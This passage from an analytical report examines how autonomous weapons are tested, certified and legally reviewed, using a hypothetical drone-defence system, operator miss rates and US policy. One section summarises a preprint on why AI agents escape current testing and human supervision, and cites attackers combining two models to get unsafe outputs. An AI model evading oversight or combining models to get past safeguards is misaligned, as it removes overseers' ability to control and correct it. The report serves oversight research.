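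The argument is the easiest part to leave out. In the earlier snow example, faultless trials in fine weather would be real evidence, but no sound argument would connect them to a claim about winter.

An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger, and that the people involved had tended to assume the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who looks for ways each claim could be false gives some protection against this.

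### A fragment for the base-defence system

The case for fielding the hypothetical system that defends a base against drones with interceptor missiles would fail under the time budget worked out earlier, because the operator's abort would arrive too late in about 31% of engagements. The rest of this example assumes that a longer-range radar has solved this problem. The main claim is that, inside its operating envelope, the system hits a friendly aircraft in at most one encounter in 1,000. The case for this claim has two branches, one on the machine and one on its operator.

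| Branch | Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone in at most 1% of encounters | Trials on data that developers have never seen, in the expected mix of conditions |
| Machine | The system never launches without a valid authorisation | Formal proof for the gate, with tests of its clock and inputs |
| Machine | An abort turns the interceptor away within 1.5 seconds | Range trials, including trials under jamming |
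| Operator | Operators have enough time to decide | Time budget, checked with operators in a simulator |
| Operator | Operators abort even when a superior wants the shot | Standing orders, and exercises that create this conflict |
| Operator | Operators miss at most 10% of planted errors | Experiment with trained operators that also counts needless aborts |
| Operator | Operators miss at most 10% of the errors that the machine makes by itself | None from the usual tests |

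Evidence for one of the last two claims may not support the other, because testers choose the planted errors and the machine's own errors may be much harder to see. The claims look alike, so a busy official could easily accept the same evidence for both.

### Errors that fool both the machine and the operator

In the earlier formula, *e* × *m*, *m* is the share of the machine's own errors that operators miss, which may differ from the share of planted errors they miss. Suppose the machine errs in 1% of encounters and operators miss 10% of planted errors. Using 10% for *m* gives a harm rate of 0.1%, which just meets the limit in the main claim. But if the cases the machine gets wrong also tend to be hard for people, and operators miss 60% of the machine's errors, harm occurs in 0.6% of encounters, six times the limit.

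A large difference like this can arise even if operators do well on average. Suppose that 5% of encounters are hard, for example because an aircraft flies low in haze with a faulty transponder. Both the machine and the operator do much worse in these encounters:

| Encounters | Share of total | Machine errs | Operator misses a planted error | Harm as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
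| Hard | 5% | 18% | 66% | 0.594% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 7% | 0.007% |
| All | 100% | about 1% | about 10% | about 0.6% |

If testers planted errors evenly across all encounters, they would find that operators miss 10% of them. But about nine in ten of the machine's own errors occur in the hard encounters, where operators miss two-thirds of errors.

Dependence can also lower the rate of harm. For example, a program might mistake an oddly painted helicopter for a drone when any person would recognise it at a glance. With averages of 1% and 10%, the rate of harm could be anywhere from zero to 1%. An assessor with no evidence about dependence should therefore give the operator no credit and claim only 1%.

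To measure the dependence, testers can collect the machine's real errors and show them to operators. At an error rate of 1%, 5,000 recorded encounters with friendly aircraft would yield about 50 errors. Testers would replay some of these to one group of operators, in real time and among many correct classifications. A second group would see ordinary encounters in which testers had changed a correct label to a wrong one. About 20 operators in each group, each shown one error, would probably be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 60% from one of 10%. Distinguishing 20% from 10% would take about 200 operators in each group, even though that difference would double the harm. None of the operator experiments described earlier made this comparison.

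Once testers know how often operators miss the machine's own errors, they can multiply that rate by the machine's error rate. If 29 operators each catch one of the machine's errors, the test supports a 10% limit on misses at 95% confidence. If the recordings also support the 1% limit on machine errors at 95% confidence, the 0.1% claim holds at the same confidence. A system that broke the 0.1% limit must exceed at least one of the other two limits, and would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. Supporting the same claim by testing complete encounters would take 2,995 encounters without a failure. The result applies only to the software version tested, because a new version may make different errors.

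Designers can reduce the dependence by giving the operator information that the machine doesn't use, such as a call from an observer near the runway. Adding a second operator looking at the same misleading screen would probably help much less.

### A review of 240 testing practices

The August 2026 preprint on AI agents in military headquarters also discusses dependence between parts. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and may remember earlier work. The Pentagon announced a network of such agents in June and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The preprint examines how much confidence current testing methods can justify.

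The researchers screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test, then whether seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and delegation, undermine that assumption. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions and judged that agents weaken all of them. The last column below applies the same questions to the base-defence system, which the preprint does not discuss.

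| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption | The base-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that they can sample | It invents new sequences of actions | It has few actions, but learned recognition can fail unpredictably within a class |
| They can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult | Its sensors are fixed, but an enemy can feed them false signals |
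| The connected systems and tools are fixed | It gains tools or further agents after approval | The assumption holds until someone links it to another radar |
| Repeated trials are independent runs of a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step | The assumption mostly holds if trials are not near-copies |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version | The software stays the same, but the enemy does not |
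| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes | The assumption holds |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass one another ambiguous text | Radar, software and operator can fail together |
| An operator can act as a control | Its speed and opacity outrun the operator | The assumption is in doubt |

The researchers conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about such systems, but that testers might support ten narrower ones if the methods mature:

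- Three concern specification. The agent has a bounded role, evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even if its final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
- Three concern stability. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified, and get a correction to everything that relied on the old information in time.
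- Four concern groups of agents. Testers establish confidence in the assembled group afresh, can observe and test the messages between agents, can trace failures to their origin, and can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the group.

A 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited in the preprint, illustrates why testing the parts separately is not enough. Attackers who used two apparently safe models together got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. A tester who had examined each model separately would have badly underestimated the risk, although the experiment did not involve a command system.

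The eight assumptions are a useful checklist. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and inferred from descriptions of agents and methods that agents weaken these assumptions. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the methods they suggest come from other preprints and have not been tested in military command.

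### The missing assessment of supervision

The preprint has no assurance claim for whether a person can supervise an agent effectively. The researchers call this the largest gap and write that the promise of human oversight currently "rests on the presence of an operator". One reason they give for the gap is that supervision concerns the operator and system as a pair, and testing it requires human-subject methods outside the practices they reviewed. The other is that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system to the right degree without a stable measure of the system's performance.

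Their second reason is stronger for agents than for simpler weapons. An agent that remembers last week's work may perform differently this week, so a measured miss rate could soon be out of date. The base-defence system's software stays the same between updates, so testers can measure its error rate and then its operators' miss rate without waiting for a theory of how to supervise agents.

The researchers also exclude narrow rule-based systems and conventional machine learning from their analysis, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to most autonomous weapons now in use. The table suggests that several of the assumptions hold much better for a weapon with fixed sensors, a fixed objective and no memory. The main exception is supervision, since Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 even though they had no AI agents to supervise.

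### Earning permission step by step

Under task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks under particular conditions, and widen the permission as evidence accumulates. Pilots qualify in a similar way, starting with simple flights in good weather. For the base-defence system, the steps might be:

| Permission | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Recommend targets to a crew that fires by hand | Trials on recorded data and on a range |
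| Fire automatically at small drones while no friendly aircraft are flying | Record of its recommendations, and tests of its limits on area, time and target type |
| Fire automatically while friendly aircraft are flying, at one drone at a time | Operators' miss rate for the machine's own errors |
| Fire automatically at several drones at once | The same test with objects that appear seconds apart |

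Fielding the system in steps has a clear advantage over a single yes-or-no decision, because the base gets some protection early and a mistake at the first step does little harm. But success at one step is limited evidence for the next. If the system makes 500 independent recommendations without an error, its error rate in those conditions is probably below 0.6%. That record shows little about how well operators will later supervise automatic fire, because they may stop looking at every target once they no longer have to fire by hand.

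Commanders will also want to skip steps during an attack, when doing so is most dangerous. Officials should therefore decide in advance who may widen a system's permission in an emergency and when the earlier limits return. The scheme also needs a way to reverse a step, so that a system that starts making more errors loses its latest permission without a debate over whether to withdraw the system altogether.

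A related proposal is to certify a human-machine team, meaning a trained crew together with a particular version of the software and display. Testers would then measure the team's performance directly. US policy doesn't require this. The Department of Defense's directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, but that doesn't show how well a particular crew works with a particular version of the system.

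The main difficulty is that teams change. Crew members move to other posts, and an army with 40 crews and monthly updates would have to run 480 team tests a year to test every crew after each update. It could instead test a random sample of crews after each update, and retest every crew only when the display or the division of work changes. The sample would show how crews perform in general but could miss a weak crew, so each crew would still need its own regular check.

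### When evidence should expire

A certificate needs an end date as well as a scope. The preprint on agents recommends stating in advance what makes evidence expire and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A date alone is a crude rule because some evidence goes out of date faster than other evidence. A proof about the firing gate holds until someone changes the gate, its inputs or the rule it enforces. The results of an operator experiment may no longer apply after crews get a new display or go months without seeing an error.

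The results of jamming trials can go out of date much faster. If the enemy has a 5% chance each month of changing its methods enough to make the trials irrelevant, the results have a 54% chance of still applying after one year and 16% after three. No test inside the programme would reveal the change, so somebody has to compare the test conditions regularly with intelligence about the enemy.

For systems that change without an announced update, the preprint suggests keeping a frozen copy of the certified version and running it on a sample of the fielded system's inputs. If the two start to behave differently, the fielded system has drifted. Agreement shows only that it has not drifted, and the certified version itself may no longer suit the conditions. Like retesting in service, this comparison works only if someone has the authority to act on the result.

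### What lawyers need from testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how to carry out this review or require states to publish the result.

Lawyers assessing an ordinary shell can rely largely on its blast, fragments and accuracy. An autonomous weapon also chooses what to hit, so they need to know how often it mistakes protected people and objects for targets. As with the tunnel robot, a single figure for overall accuracy is not enough, and they need separate error rates for each kind of object and setting. They also need to know what the weapon does when it is uncertain, how far it can stray outside its permitted area, and how often operators can cancel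 an attack in time.

With such data, a review can end in a restriction instead of a yes or no. Lawyers might approve a weapon for use against ships on the open sea but not near a harbour, where testers found that it confused fishing boats with patrol craft. The operating envelope would then become a legal condition. If testers have never tried the weapon near fishing boats, the lawyers have to guess how it would behave there or refuse to approve that use.

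A review before fielding can't settle whether each later attack is lawful. A commander must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive at the time and place of each attack. An update that retrains the weapon can also change what it attacks without changing anything a lawyer can see, and such a change should count as a reason for another review.

The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires legal reviews through its own rules. Britain is a party, and its AI rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, also requires ethical risk assessments and named senior officers responsible for AI. Higher risks need approval from more senior people. These duties make it clearer who answers for a decision, but they do not specify how many errors an operator may miss, so the project team still has to set that figure and defend it.

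### American approval and the Senate bill

Most autonomous weapons that need senior approval in the United States need it twice. Under the 2023 directive, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

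At the earlier review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing. At the later one, they verify that the interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. They also check that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor it in service. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

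The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Including the objectives is sensible, because a weapon that never fires would have no unintended engagements. But the directive leaves the officials to decide what levels are acceptable, and they can do so after seeing the results.

The invented base-defence system falls under the exemption described earlier, so it would not need this senior review, but it would still need a legal review and realistic testing. The vehicle that scored 61% in the NATO scenario is a harder case because, although a vehicle is an object, the system fires at it based on what it infers about the driver.

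In June 2026, U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed putting much of the directive into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, published as an unnumbered draft, would require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to verify each weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. Each verification would remain valid for three years. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, whichever acquisition route it took.

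The three-year limit would improve on a rule that depends entirely on someone noticing a substantial change, but three years is still long for evidence about jamming or software that changes every month. The draft also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, without defining the phrase. Two versions of a recognition program can share nearly all their code and still make different errors.

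The exceptions weaken the draft more, because it exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept objects attacking at speed or in very large numbers. Unlike the directive, the draft does not limit this exemption to defending places or platforms with people in them. As worded, it would also leave the exempted weapons outside the test director's new duty, which covers only systems subject to the bill's general policy. The bill would therefore do nothing for the base-defence system, although the directive's testing rules would still apply to it while they remained in force.

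Another exception would allow a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision, and notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. Supporting such a finding would take extensive testing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a weapon that harms friendly aircraft in 0.1% of encounters from one that does so in 0.2%, testers would need about 23,500 encounters with each weapon, and an operator for every encounter with the supervised one.

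### Faster fielding or independent testing

People may die while a useful system waits for approval. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems that makes this argument official policy. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must use relevant test results from other services and grant interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November.

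Suppose that drones kill one person a month at a base and that a new system would prevent all of these deaths. Delaying the system for a three-month test would lead to three deaths. If the test has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, it saves two lives on average, and the base should field the system at once. At 40% it saves four lives on average, and the base should test first. The expected deaths are equal at 30%, but nobody knows before the test how likely it is to reveal such a fault.

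An interim approval can change this balance. If the system may fire automatically only while no friendly aircraft are flying, it might prevent two-thirds of the deaths during the test. The delay would then lead to one death instead of three, and the test would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of finding the fault. This is a good argument for time-limited permission if the restriction removes the danger and the permission actually ends.

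Reusing results can save time without losing evidence. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* says that services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Deciding what counts as the same use is difficult. For example, a test over an empty desert is much better evidence for fielding a system over another empty desert than for fielding it beside an airport.

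The memo also says legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to read a good test report but not to commission a missing trial, so lawyers need the power to say the information is incomplete. Officials who refuse a request must give a written reason, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the Secretary's office. These rules could make approving a system easier than refusing it, so officials who approve one should also have to record the evidence they relied on.

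Advocates of speed add that real use reveals more about a system than tests on a range. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to build a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Exercises with front-line units can expose a confusing display much sooner than a formal test at the end of development. But the result of a competition depends on what its organisers count. If they count drones destroyed but not friendly aircraft spared, a system that fires too readily may win.

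The case for independent testing is that developers want orders and programme managers want to keep their schedules, so both have reason to repeat a failed trial or leave out a hard condition. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. It also reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would give a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational tests. The organisation that wanted the weapons in service could then also judge whether they were ready.

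Supporters of this arrangement can fairly reply that the units that use a weapon suffer when it fails, and know better than a distant office how they will fight with it. These units therefore have a strong reason to look for faults that endanger their own troops, but less reason to look for faults that endanger civilians or another service's aircraft, or to publish how often their own operators failed to intervene.

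Independent testers can oversee trials they do not run by setting the pass marks before testing starts, keeping back some of the test data, and receiving every result, including those from failed and abandoned runs. The units can then test at their own pace, and most of the extra time goes into planning. This oversight still requires skilled staff. The Pentagon's operational test office has been losing them, while the Senate draft would give it more systems to judge.
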